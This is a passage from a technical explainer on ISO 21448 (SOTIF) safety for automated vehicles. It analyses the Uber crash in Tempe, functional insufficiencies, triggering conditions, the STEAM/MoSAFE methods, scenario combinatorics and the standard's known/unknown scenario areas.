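The system detected her when she was about 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash. Each time it reclassified her, however, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history, so it did not detect that she was moving sideways. It planned to steer around her on the right 1.5 seconds before impact. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

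The system now recognised an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her to do so.

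After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, with the car traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

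The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin a response that would have prevented the crash.

### Sorting the causes

The Uber software's changing classifications were a performance insufficiency, since the software could not recognise what its sensors had detected. ISO's example of the emergency brake and the road sign similarly gives "misclassification by algorithm" as a possible insufficiency.

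The software followed its design when it discarded the tracking history, but the rule itself was wrong. This was therefore an insufficiency of specification in the element that predicted paths. The rule might have been harmless with a classifier that seldom changed its output, but this one changed its output often, so the rule repeatedly erased the best evidence that the woman was crossing the road. Treating every unknown object as static was a similar mistake.

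The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber left this gap in the specification even though it knew that its cars could encounter jaywalking pedestrians. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber trained them for such encounters with motorised dummies.

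It is less clear how much this gap contributed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalking. But the report also explains that the software could use observed speed to predict the path of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. The missing goal concerned objects already classified as pedestrians, and the software never classified her as one. Neither NTSB document explains whether the crosswalk also influenced the classification. If it did not, adding the goal without improving the classifier would probably have made no difference.

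The suppressed braking was a deliberate choice about how the whole car should behave, so it belongs to the specification at vehicle level. It also shows how a performance insufficiency can lead to an insufficiency of specification, since Uber wrote the rule to cope with false alarms from an unreliable system. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable from a technical perspective, but found that Uber increased the risk by designing the car not to brake when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it.

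Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. A simple calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the car had begun braking at 1.2 seconds and stayed within its limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ made the braking build up slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph.

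Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. These were technical limits, but driving without an equivalent replacement was again a specification decision. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. Uber later solved both technical problems by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which command should have priority.

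The operator's inattention was indirect misuse, since it left the hazardous behaviour uncontrolled but did not cause it. The NTSB found that she knew how the system worked, so she had not simply misunderstood it. The misuse was foreseeable, because Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the months before the crash. The car had a camera pointed at the operator, but Uber checked the recordings only occasionally. The specification was insufficient under the misuse part of the definition, because it did not require the car to detect a distracted operator. Uber later added a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

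The NTSB instead named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. These shortcomings help explain why the insufficiencies remained in the car, but they are not functional insufficiencies themselves.

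In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed the path prediction, the braking and other parts of the software, so the result does not show which change was decisive.

### A detector that meets its requirement

Under ISO 21448's definitions, an insufficiency of specification and a performance insufficiency can both contribute to the same accident. Suppose a specification requires a car to detect 99% of pedestrians, tests confirm that it does, and the car then kills a pedestrian it failed to detect. The detector met its requirement but still had a performance insufficiency, which the standard defines as a technical limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour, not as a failure to meet a requirement. The specification was also insufficient if it permitted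 too many misses.

Sensor range raises the same difficulty. ISO lists a sensor's limited range as a performance insufficiency, while Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a detection range inadequate for the operational design domain as an example of insufficient specification. Both classifications are reasonable, because the range is a property of the device and choosing that device for a fast road is an engineering decision.

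In such cases, it helps to ask whether flawless sensors and algorithms would have prevented the harm under the same rules, and whether different rules would have prevented it with the same technology. For a cruise control with a rule that is too short, only different rules would help. For Tempe, the answer to both questions is probably yes. The system could have predicted the woman's path across the road if it had steadily classified her as a pedestrian, or if it had kept her tracking history when the classification changed.

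A different specification could nearly always have prevented the hazardous behaviour, because a rule could have made the car drive more slowly or kept it off the road. Almost any performance insufficiency can therefore be redescribed as an insufficient specification. The reverse is not true, because better radar will not correct a wrongly specified following distance.

Insufficiency of specification is especially hard to distinguish from performance insufficiency in software that predicts and plans. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that engineers can compare the output of perception with what was really there, but have no such ground truth for prediction and planning. They give the example of a prediction that excludes a plausible turn by another vehicle. Uber's software similarly excluded a plausible crossing, which could be called either poor prediction or a missing rule. It is also unclear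 to what extent detectors trained on examples have a specification at all.

Labelling a problem an insufficiency of specification rather than a performance insufficiency often makes no practical difference. If a requirement of 99% is too low and better detectors are available, the manufacturer has to raise the requirement and then improve the detector to meet it.

The distinction between insufficient specification and insufficient performance matters when the requirement measures the wrong thing. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a detector can miss an obstacle in a single camera frame without danger, because the car can compensate by braking harder a moment later. Missing the same obstacle repeatedly is dangerous. Two detectors can both achieve 99% per frame and differ greatly in this respect. If the first detector's misses are independent, the chance that it misses a pedestrian in ten frames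 in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If the second detector's misses all concern the same few people, it may never detect one pedestrian in a hundred.

An average can also hide differences between conditions. If one encounter in ten happens at night, a detector that finds 99.9% of pedestrians by day and 91% at night still finds 99% overall. More training on daytime pictures would improve the average but leave most of the danger. These cases need a different requirement, such as a separate detection rate for night or a limit on how often the total time without detection during an approach may become dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose limits of the second kind.

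A better detection requirement would not have addressed the problem in Tempe, where the system detected the woman for 5.6 seconds. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar case, in which a robotaxi detected both halves of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. A manufacturer that attributed such crashes to poor detection might buy better sensors but keep the rule that discards their detections.

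When no available detector is good enough, a stricter requirement alone does not help, and the manufacturer has to change what the car does. It can lower the car's speed, exclude night driving or add another means of detection. Uber, for example, resumed testing in December 2018 at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop.

Perhaps neither the detector nor the requirement needs to change. If the manufacturer derived the 99% from a defensible acceptance criterion, the remaining misses may be part of the residual risk it accepted. A single death does not prove that the estimate was wrong, but the manufacturer would still have to check whether the person who died belonged to a group, such as people pushing bicycles at night, that the detector misses far more often than one time in a hundred.

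## Triggering conditions and the path to harm

ISO calls the specific condition of a scenario that activates an insufficiency a triggering condition, and places it at the start of a cause-and-effect model that ends with harm. For example, a detector that misses people pushing bicycles at night endangers people only when the car meets such a person.

### From the road sign to the collision

The emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle can illustrate the steps:

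1. The car meets a triggering condition, for instance a sign that looks like the back of a van in low sun.
2. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, here a classifier that cannot tell the two apart.
3. The classifier reports a vehicle that does not exist. ISO calls such a result of an element an output insufficiency.
4. The car brakes hard. This is hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, and it creates a hazard, the potential for a rear-end collision.
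5. Another car is following closely, so the hazard can now lead to harm. The combination is a hazardous event.
6. Neither driver gains enough control of the situation, and the cars collide.

In this model, only the hazard is the source of the harm, while the car behind and its driver's slow reaction are contributing factors. An insufficiency at vehicle level skips the third step. For example, a cruise control with too short a following distance can create a hazard even if none of its elements produces a wrong output.

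An insufficiency of an element is "single-point" if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour once triggered, and "multiple-point" if it does so only together with insufficiencies of other elements. Which type it is depends on the architecture. Suppose an emergency brake has a camera and a radar and acts only when both report a vehicle. A camera that mistakes a road sign for a van has a multiple-point insufficiency, because the radar must err too before the brake acts. A camera that overlooks a real van has a single-point insufficiency, because one missed detection is enough to prevent braking. If either sensor alone can activate the brake, the false detection is single-point and the missed detection is multiple-point. Redundancy that protects against needless braking can therefore make missed braking more likely.

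### Misuse and the highway assistant

Direct misuse may be only part of a triggering condition. For example, a driver who switches on a highway function in a city may be in no danger until the car reaches a stop sign that the function cannot detect. The misuse and the sign then form the triggering condition together. Direct and indirect misuse both describe what the person does, regardless of how well the car handles it. ISO counts switching on a function outside its operational design domain (ODD) as direct misuse even if the car can block it, and counts falling asleep as indirect misuse even if the car detects it.

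Indirect misuse usually involves two insufficiencies, as ISO shows with a level 2 highway assistant that has a camera to detect an inattentive driver. For harm to occur, three things have to come together:

- One condition triggers an insufficiency in the sensing of the road, and the car follows a wrong path.
- The driver is inattentive and does not correct it in time.
- Another condition triggers an insufficiency in the driver camera, so the system does not detect the inattention.

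Under the standard's definitions, an insufficiency is single-point if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour or to uncaught misuse. Both insufficiencies can therefore be single-point even though neither is enough to hurt anyone, because harm here requires both hazardous behaviour and uncaught misuse.

How often the three coincide depends on whether they have a common cause. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant steers wrongly once in 1,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 5% of the time, and the camera misses one case of inattention in ten. If these are independent, they coincide once in 200,000 hours. But low sun could both disrupt road sensing and lead the driver to put on sunglasses that interfere with the driver camera. If the steering errors happen only in low sun, and the camera then misses half the cases of inattention, all three coincide once in 40,000 hours.

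### Searching for triggers before testing

Under Clause 7 of the standard, engineers are meant to look for potential insufficiencies and triggers by analysis before they test the system. The clause suggests many methods. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, by Mirko Conrad and Georg Schildbach, lists several, including analysis of requirements, the ODD, system architecture, algorithms, boundary values and field experience.

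Engineers can start from a known limit and identify the situations that would expose it. Conrad and Schildbach give the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The car follows others safely on a straight road, but when a slower vehicle is ahead on a bend, the radar detects it late and the car brakes too late to avoid a collision.

Engineers can also start from a list of scenario factors, such as road layout, weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and work out how each would affect the sensors and the planner. An annex to the 2021 draft of the standard includes an example of how to construct such factors and a method for deriving misuse scenarios. Starting from factors can reveal an unsuspected limit, but only if the relevant factor is on the list. Working outwards from the system's limits finds triggers only for limits that engineers already know.

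System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), covered in the same annex, examines the commands in a system. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the driver. For each command, they then ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Finally, they ask what could cause each dangerous case. For example, an emergency brake system could command braking on a clear road because its software mistakes a sign for a vehicle.

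STPA can also find conflicts between functions that each work as specified. ISO mentions a parking brake that engages while an automated driving function is active, which a search through sensor limits would probably miss. But STPA covers any cause of a dangerous command, so engineers still have to sort the results. Conrad and Schildbach found that some of the triggering conditions in a published STPA of a lane-keeping system did not seem to fit the standard's definition.

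### Changing the system, its limits or its user

Once engineers find a trigger, they assess whether the system's response to it is acceptable. If it is not, Clause 8 describes several kinds of remedy.

Developers can change the system, for example by improving a detector or moving a sensor to a place where vibration disturbs it less. They can also make the software that uses the detector less sensitive to the detector's errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest using larger safety margins for this.

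A manufacturer can restrict the function, usually by narrowing its operational design domain (ODD). The car must then be able to recognise the excluded condition, or the manufacturer must choose a limit that is easy to check, such as a temperature.

The system can hand over control to the driver or, at higher levels of automation, bring the car to a minimal risk condition. This works for a sensor blocked by ice if the system can detect the blockage, but not for the misread sign, because a classifier that gives the sign a high score as a vehicle provides no signal that anything is wrong.

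The manufacturer can counter misuse by monitoring the driver, preventing activation in the wrong places and explaining the function's limits better. Handing control back to the driver also depends on these measures, since a sleeping driver cannot take over.

Each remedy changes the specification, so the last step in Clause 8 is to feed the changes back into the design activities in Clause 5. A modified system can have new triggering conditions, so engineers may have to repeat the search.

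### STEAM and MoSAFE

Czarnecki and Kuwajima object that the standard recommends analysing the architecture for insufficiencies but gives no concrete method, and that its model treats an error as a single occurrence. Their error model, STEAM, replaces the single wrong output with a sequence of errors over time. A hazardous error pattern is a class of such sequences, such as all those in which a detector misses an obstacle for more than a certain total time. One sequence usually causes another, so errors in perception lead to errors in prediction and planning before the car misbehaves.

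STEAM also sorts scenario conditions by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect how hazardous behaviour leads to harm. For a car that uses a camera and fails to brake, an obstacle ahead affects both, the obstacle's colour affects only the input, and road friction affects only the outcome. Engineers can ignore conditions that affect neither. In this scheme, every triggering condition affects the input.

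MoSAFE, their method of analysis, works backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the errors that could cause it. In their main example, a car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a vehicle standing 117.5 metres ahead. It should brake at a gentle 1 m/s² and stop five metres short after 15 seconds, but can brake at up to 8 m/s². The planner continually calculates the braking it needs as

*a = v² / (2(d − 5))*,

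where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *d* the remaining distance in metres. Lost braking therefore leads to harder braking later, and this makes some large errors harmless. If the car applied only half the calculated braking throughout, it would overshoot its stopping point by less than two metres.

Complete interruptions of braking are more dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume that the car accelerates towards its original speed during each one. Two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds could then cause a collision at 6 m/s, and a single interruption at the worst moment needs only 2.39 seconds to do the same. Interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a crash. Above 3.57 seconds, the impact can exceed 10.3 m/s and reach the highest severity class.

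The next step is to find every sequence of errors at a component's input that would produce these interruptions at its output. This set is called the weakest precondition. For the planner it is simple, because the planner stops braking whenever the obstacle disappears from its input. The planner gets its input from a tracker, which keeps an object in the car's picture of the road for several frames after the last detection. The tracker's exact precondition is hard to compute, but the tracker can remove missed detections and never adds any. A crash in this scenario therefore requires the detector to miss the obstacle in at least 19 of 150 frames. The calculation leaves out reaction delays and errors in measured speed and distance.

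They do not attempt such reasoning for the detector itself, which is a neural network. Instead, they propose testing it under different conditions to estimate how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each, then multiplying each estimate by how often the car meets that condition. Adding up the results gives a crash rate that a manufacturer can compare with its acceptance criterion.

To check the model against simulation, it was adjusted to a real driving software stack in a detailed simulator, and reaction delays were added. The model then predicted that 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. Simulations of 23 to 27 missed frames at the worst moment, with 100 runs for each number, produced no collisions at 23, collisions in 17% of runs at 24, and collisions in every run at 27. The model's prediction was more conservative mainly because it assumed full acceleration during the interruptions.

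Czarnecki and Kuwajima then base the detector's limit on the simulation, and propose bounding the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames. This limit has a weaker guarantee than one based on the model. With 23 misses, there were no collisions in 100 runs, but at 95% confidence the collision probability could still be as high as about 3%. The runs also tested only consecutive misses, and the claim that scattered misses are never worse relies on a theorem whose proof the paper omits.

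### A trajectory planner on the Autobahn

Conrad and Schildbach applied Clause 7 to a path planner that a supplier might sell to several carmakers. The planner is designed for German motorways and for functions from level 2 to level 4. Every 50 milliseconds it predicts the car's motion over the next six seconds and searches for the best path that respects the car's limits, the traffic rules and the distance to obstacles. This technique, model predictive control, can fail if no permitted path exists or if the search takes too long.

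Since the supplier does not know the final car, the study assumes that the planner receives a correct map and a complete list of nearby objects. The analysis is thus about planning and leaves perception aside. It produced 40 numbered triggering conditions, many with several variants, and 14 insufficiencies. Some of them led to these changes:

| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Change |
|---|---|---|
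| Traffic jam | The planner cannot form the lane that drivers leave free for ambulances | A special driving mode |
| Obstacle just beyond the six-second horizon | The car cannot stop within the horizon | A maximum speed tied to the available braking |
| Gust of wind on a bridge | The planner and the steering controller interact badly, and the car may oscillate | The first four steps of each plan stay fixed |
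| Faster car cutting in | The short gap leaves no permitted path | The planner temporarily accepts a shorter gap |
| Sudden ice | No permitted path exists | An ODD without temperatures below 4°C |
| Wild boar on the road | The planner cannot find a path in time, or at all | An ODD limited to roads with a game fence |

They also added a backup planner that runs on a separate computer, has a more accurate model of the tyres, and may ignore comfort and traffic rules. A new module switches to it when the main planner fails.

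The speed limit is the braking deceleration multiplied by six seconds, so driving at 130 km/h requires a deceleration of about 6 m/s². At a friction coefficient of 0.15, the lowest in the original ODD, a car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s², and the formula would allow only roughly 32 km/h. The formula also counts all six seconds as braking time, although the fixed steps can take up the first 0.2 seconds. This error is small, but it shows why one remedy can require checking another.

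Several remedies rely on the surrounding system in the car to detect wrong-way drivers and traffic jams, and to estimate road friction conservatively for the next six seconds. Each of these tasks can have its own insufficiencies and triggering conditions.

Conrad and Schildbach report no measurements and leave the simulations to future work, so many of their triggers remain potential ones and nobody knows how much the changes improve safety. They identified some of the triggers by brainstorming and did not use STPA. It is unknown how many triggers are missing from their list of 40.

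### When a condition counts as a trigger

Whether a condition is a trigger depends on the system. The slow vehicle on the bend is harmless for a car whose radar has a wider field of view. Triggers listed for one system are therefore only candidates for another. Conrad and Schildbach took fog, low sun and dirty lane markings from a study of lane keeping, but could not tell whether these would affect their planner or only the sensors that supply it.

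The term "triggering condition" sometimes explains very little. In ISO's version of the road sign example, the trigger is "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification of the road sign", which engineers can write in a report before they know anything about the circumstance. Conrad and Schildbach similarly know of no specific trigger for one insufficiency they list, in which the planner's search fails for numerical reasons although a path exists.

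The definition also fits omissions poorly. ISO describes a trigger as the initiator of a "subsequent system reaction". A cruise control with a following distance set for dry roads is dangerous on ice because it does not react to ice at all. If the car cannot sense friction, ice does not affect its input, so ice cannot be a trigger in STEAM either. The planner study similarly lists a car driving close behind as a trigger, although the planner ignores such cars. The car behind does not cause the sudden braking and only makes it dangerous. Calling these conditions triggers is still useful, because engineers searching for gaps in a specification have to look for what the system ignores.

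Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers need to identify triggers. Doing so may be impossible for a learned detector, since some triggers cannot be described, and they argue that error rates under each set of conditions can support a safety case even when the causes are unknown. This seems right for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It is less helpful for reducing a risk that is too high, because a manufacturer cannot exclude a condition from the ODD until someone has identified it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that knowing the cause can help to correct an insufficiency and strengthen a safety case.

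### Too many combinations

Conditions that are harmless on their own can combine into a triggering condition. Conrad and Schildbach expect critical cases when the strongest permitted side wind coincides with the steepest permitted banking of the road. They wanted to simulate such extreme values together but found the number of combinations "intractable", so they planned to combine only two extremes at a time.

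They name 15 parameters, not counting those of the chassis and suspension. If each is set only to its minimum or maximum, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulations took 54 seconds each on a desktop computer, so running all the combinations would take about three weeks. Each further parameter doubles the number of combinations. With 20 more for the chassis and suspension, there would be 34 billion, which would take the same computer almost 60,000 years.

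Most scenario factors have more than two relevant values. For 20 factors with five values each, the numbers grow as follows:

| Factors combined | Combinations of values | Time at 54 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 3 days |
| 3 | 142,500 | 3 months |
| 4 | 3 million | 5 years |
| All 20 | 95 trillion | 163 million years |

Many of these combinations are impossible, such as snow at 35°C. Even if only one in a million of all the combinations remained, the computer would still need 163 years.

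Engineers can do much better than the table suggests when testing combinations of only a few factors, because each simulation sets all 20 factors and so covers 190 pairs of values. A few dozen well-chosen runs can cover every pair. But they will miss many triggers that need three conditions, since 50 runs can cover at most 50 of the 125 combinations of values for any three factors.

Testing only extreme values can miss the most dangerous value, which may lie in the middle of the range. The planner can deal with an obstacle well inside its six-second horizon and has time to respond to one far beyond it, but an obstacle just past the horizon is dangerous.

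Engineers can sometimes use a mathematical model instead of checking every case. In the braking example of Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the detector either finds or misses the obstacle in each of 150 frames, which allows 2¹⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10⁴⁵. They prove that any sequence with fewer than 19 misses is safe, so engineers don't have to examine the sequences one by one. The proof works because simple equations describe the car's motion and the planner's rule, but engineers have no comparable theorem for predicting which images the detector will misread.

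## Known and unknown, hazardous and non-hazardous scenarios

Engineers cannot test every combination of conditions, so ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether anyone knows of them. This gives four areas, which ISO introduced in the 2019 specification and kept in the 2022 standard:

| Area | Scenarios | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, non-hazardous | Keep or enlarge |
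| 2 | Known, hazardous | Evaluate the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Find as many as possible and show that the remaining risk is low enough |
| 4 | Unknown, non-hazardous | None (the 2019 edition lists this area only for completeness) |

Areas 2 and 3 need different kinds of evidence. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) that a manufacturer has to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO recommends methods including long fleet tests and the exploration of real traffic.

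ISO had renamed the 2019 edition's "unsafe" scenarios "hazardous" by its draft of January 2021. The new term fits the rest of the vocabulary better, because a safe car may still, very rarely, behave dangerously in a known scenario. Under the old wording, that scenario would be "unsafe" even though the car is safe.

ISO also changed the aim for area 3. In 2019 the aim was to minimise the area "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort", so a company could claim to have achieved it after spending a reasonable test budget. The 2022 edition requires the manufacturer to show "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, however much effort that takes.

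### Ice from a truck

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an automated car behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. If the engineers of a motorway function have never thought of this scenario, it is in area 3.

One winter, a plate slides off a truck in front of a test car. The car reacts badly, and the safety driver has to take over. The engineers now know of the scenario, so it moves to area 2.

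Putze and colleagues then identify two functional insufficiencies as causes. The first, a performance insufficiency, is that the sensors can observe the load of the vehicle in front only to a limited extent, so the car does not increase its distance. The second, an insufficiency of specification, is that the specified evasive manoeuvre is inadequate for a falling load. The failure to increase the distance is an omission, and Putze and colleagues stress that omissions make up an important share of hazardous behaviour.

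A simple calculation shows how much distance the car needs. Assume that the plate stays where it lands, and that the car reacts after half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a speed of *v* metres per second it needs

*0.5v + v²/12*

metres to stop. This is about 52 metres at 80 km/h and 78 metres at 100 km/h.

The manufacturer might therefore require a gap of 60 metres and a speed of no more than 80 km/h behind trucks in freezing weather. If tests confirm that the car now stops in time, the scenario moves to area 1. But on a slippery road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 73 metres to stop from 80 km/h. That version of the scenario stays in area 2, so the engineers have to split the original scenario into two.

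The larger gap may also encourage other drivers to cut in. A modification can thus make some scenarios more frequent, or make the car behave hazardously in scenarios it used to handle well. ISO expects area 1 to grow and areas 2 and 3 to shrink during development, but individual scenarios can move from area 1 into area 2 or 3.

### What "known" means

Clause 3 of the 2022 standard defines 34 terms but not "known". In the example, people who drive behind trucks in winter already knew about falling ice, but the engineers did not. A supplier may have tested for it without telling the carmaker, in which case the scenario is known in one company and unknown in the other. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", but does not specify who has to know of it. For a safety case, it makes sense to count a scenario as known only if the people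 responsible for releasing the car know of it. A near miss that a test driver has logged but nobody has analysed would not count.

It is also unclear whether a scenario counts as "known" when engineers know that it occurs or only when they know its outcome. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber knew that its cars would meet jaywalking pedestrians, but it apparently did not know how its software would respond to a woman pushing a bicycle. Delseny and colleagues take "known" to mean prior knowledge that a scenario occurs in operation, which would make this scenario known even if Uber did not know its outcome.

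The clause titles of the final standard are consistent with this reading. Clause 10 was about evaluating "known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)" in the 2021 draft, but is about evaluating "known scenarios" in the 2022 edition. Engineers evaluate a known scenario partly to find out whether it is hazardous. Until they have done this, they can't tell whether it belongs in area 1 or area 2.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) interprets the areas quite differently. It gives input from outside the distribution of the training data as an example of the unsafe and unknown, and input from outside the operational design domain (ODD) as an example of the unsafe and known. This makes "known" depend on the training data instead of on what the engineers know, and the two can differ. A team may deliberately leave snow out of the training data because the function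 will never drive in snow, while knowing very well that the detector would fail there. A detector can also misread an image that closely resembles its training images, and retraining can change which images it misreads.

A familiar class of scenarios can also contain an unknown one. Suppose a team has tested thousands of pedestrians crossing the road in daylight, and has put "pedestrian crossing in daylight" in area 1. Then someone crosses carrying a large mirror, a case the team hadn't anticipated. The mirror hides most of the person and shows the camera a moving piece of sky or street. It can also deflect a lidar beam, so that the car measures the distance to a reflected object instead of the distance to the mirror. Under ISO's 2019 text, a use case, which is a group of related scenarios, can include both known and unknown ones.

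### Abstract, logical and concrete scenarios

Whether the person with the mirror is a new scenario depends on how much detail a description contains. Engineers commonly distinguish these levels:

- An abstract scenario describes what happens in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car".
- A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges. The car might drive at 30 to 50 km/h, the pedestrian might walk at 3 to 7 km/h and step onto the road 10 to 60 metres ahead.
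- A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, for instance 42 km/h, 5 km/h and 31 metres.

A logical scenario with three parameters is like a box, and each concrete scenario is a point in it. ISO's 2019 text describes a test case as a logical scenario with specific parameter values and pass/fail criteria.

Reichenbächer and colleagues, at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, are developing a way to derive such scenarios from drives recorded by production cars. In their example, a car overtakes the recording car, moves in front of it, slows down, accelerates again and changes back to the left lane. Software first divides the drive into manoeuvres such as following a lane or changing lanes. This is enough to find every case in which a car cuts in and then slows down, but it gives little indication of how dangerous each case was, because it leaves out speeds and distances.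 They therefore fit an equation to each manoeuvre that gives the vehicle's position over time. One candidate is a fifth-degree polynomial, whose six coefficients they adjust to match the measurements.

The method focuses on how road users move, so it would probably record the path of the person with the mirror but not the mirror. More detailed recordings would still have gaps. According to ISO, only a simulation can contain a complete scene, and what sensors perceive in the real world is incomplete, inaccurate and uncertain.

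The logical scenario above has no parameter for what a pedestrian carries, so engineers could test every combination of its parameter values without testing a pedestrian carrying a mirror. They could add the parameter only after somebody had thought of it.

The size of area 3 can depend on how detailed the scenario descriptions are. If the description is only "a car drives on a road", every scenario is known, but if it includes every reflection and every crack in the asphalt, no two drives are the same and almost every scenario is unknown. A useful description would include only the conditions that change how the car behaves, but to write one, engineers would already have to know the triggering conditions they are searching for.

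### When a hazardous scenario goes well

According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, Clause 4 describes hazardous scenarios as those that cause hazardous behaviour. But one of the clause's aims is to reduce the probability that known hazardous scenarios cause hazardous behaviour, which makes sense only if these scenarios do not always cause it.

In the simulations by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the same scenario with the same number of missed frames ended in a collision in some runs but not in others. On a real road, some of the variation in outcomes comes from details that the scenario description omits, such as the angle at which a plate of ice lands.

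Engineers need a rule for when a scenario counts as hazardous. If one possible bad outcome were enough, practically every scenario would be hazardous, because a detector can err even on an empty road. The rule could instead require the probability of hazardous behaviour to exceed a threshold, but then somebody has to choose that threshold.

Putze and colleagues point out that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour". The diagrams in ISO 21448 suggest that it results from functional insufficiencies and can lead to a hazard. Defining it this way would be circular, because the standard uses hazardous behaviour to define both hazards and functional insufficiencies. Putze and colleagues propose to define hazards by harm alone, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

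This removes the circularity, but "can" is a weak condition, since almost anything a moving car does can lead to harm in some circumstances. ISO's note on acceptance criteria refers to physical parameters that define when a behaviour counts as hazardous, so a manufacturer could be more specific by setting a limit on how hard and how long a car may brake without cause. Two manufacturers with different limits might then place the same scenario in different areas. The definitions also have legal consequences. According to Putze and colleagues, compliance with ISO 21448 is sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment under German rules on the approval of automated vehicles.

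### The size of an area and its risk

The 2019 edition suggested treating the size of each area as the proportion of scenarios in it, but also described the size of area 3 as "the risk of the unknown". In the 2022 edition, an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often the scenarios occur and how severe the harm is.

A catalogue of 1,000 hazardous scenarios, with invented figures, shows how far number and risk can diverge:

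| Class | Scenarios in the catalogue | Encounters per million km | Chance of hazardous behaviour in each encounter | Hazardous behaviours per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car cutting in at a short distance | 10 | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Road sign in low sun | 40 | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Ice plate falling from a truck | 50 | 0.5 | 1 in 5 | 0.1 |
| Escaped animal on the road | 900 | 0.02 | 1 in 2 | 0.01 |

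The animals account for 90% of the scenarios but only about 1% of the hazardous behaviour, while the cars that cut in account for 1% of the scenarios and over 60% of the hazardous behaviour. If engineers completely solved the problem of escaped animals, the area would shrink to a tenth, but the rate of hazardous behaviour would fall only from 0.81 to 0.80 per million kilometres.

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, assumes that fewer hazardous scenarios mean a lower risk. This is true if nothing else changes, but a modification usually has other effects. Suppose the new software for animals also raises the chance of hazardous behaviour when a car cuts in, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000. The rate then rises from 0.81 to 0.85, although 900 of the 1,000 hazardous scenarios are gone.

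Severity can change the order again. If 1 in 100 hazardous reactions to a car cutting in injures somebody, but 1 in 10 hazardous reactions to falling ice does, the reactions to ice cause twice as many injuries.

The frequencies are also harder to determine than they appear in the table. Putze and colleagues distinguish the occurrence of a triggering condition, such as low sun behind a sign, from exposure to conditions in which the hazard can lead to harm, such as a car close behind. The standard requires manufacturers to account for any dependence between the two. For example, low sun often coincides with rush-hour traffic.

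### Making the diagram precise

Stating the areas mathematically shows what engineers have to decide first. In *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem* (2019), which is listed in ISO 21448's bibliography, Stellet, Brade and colleagues try to formalise validation in general. They give the openness of the ODD as one of the challenges.

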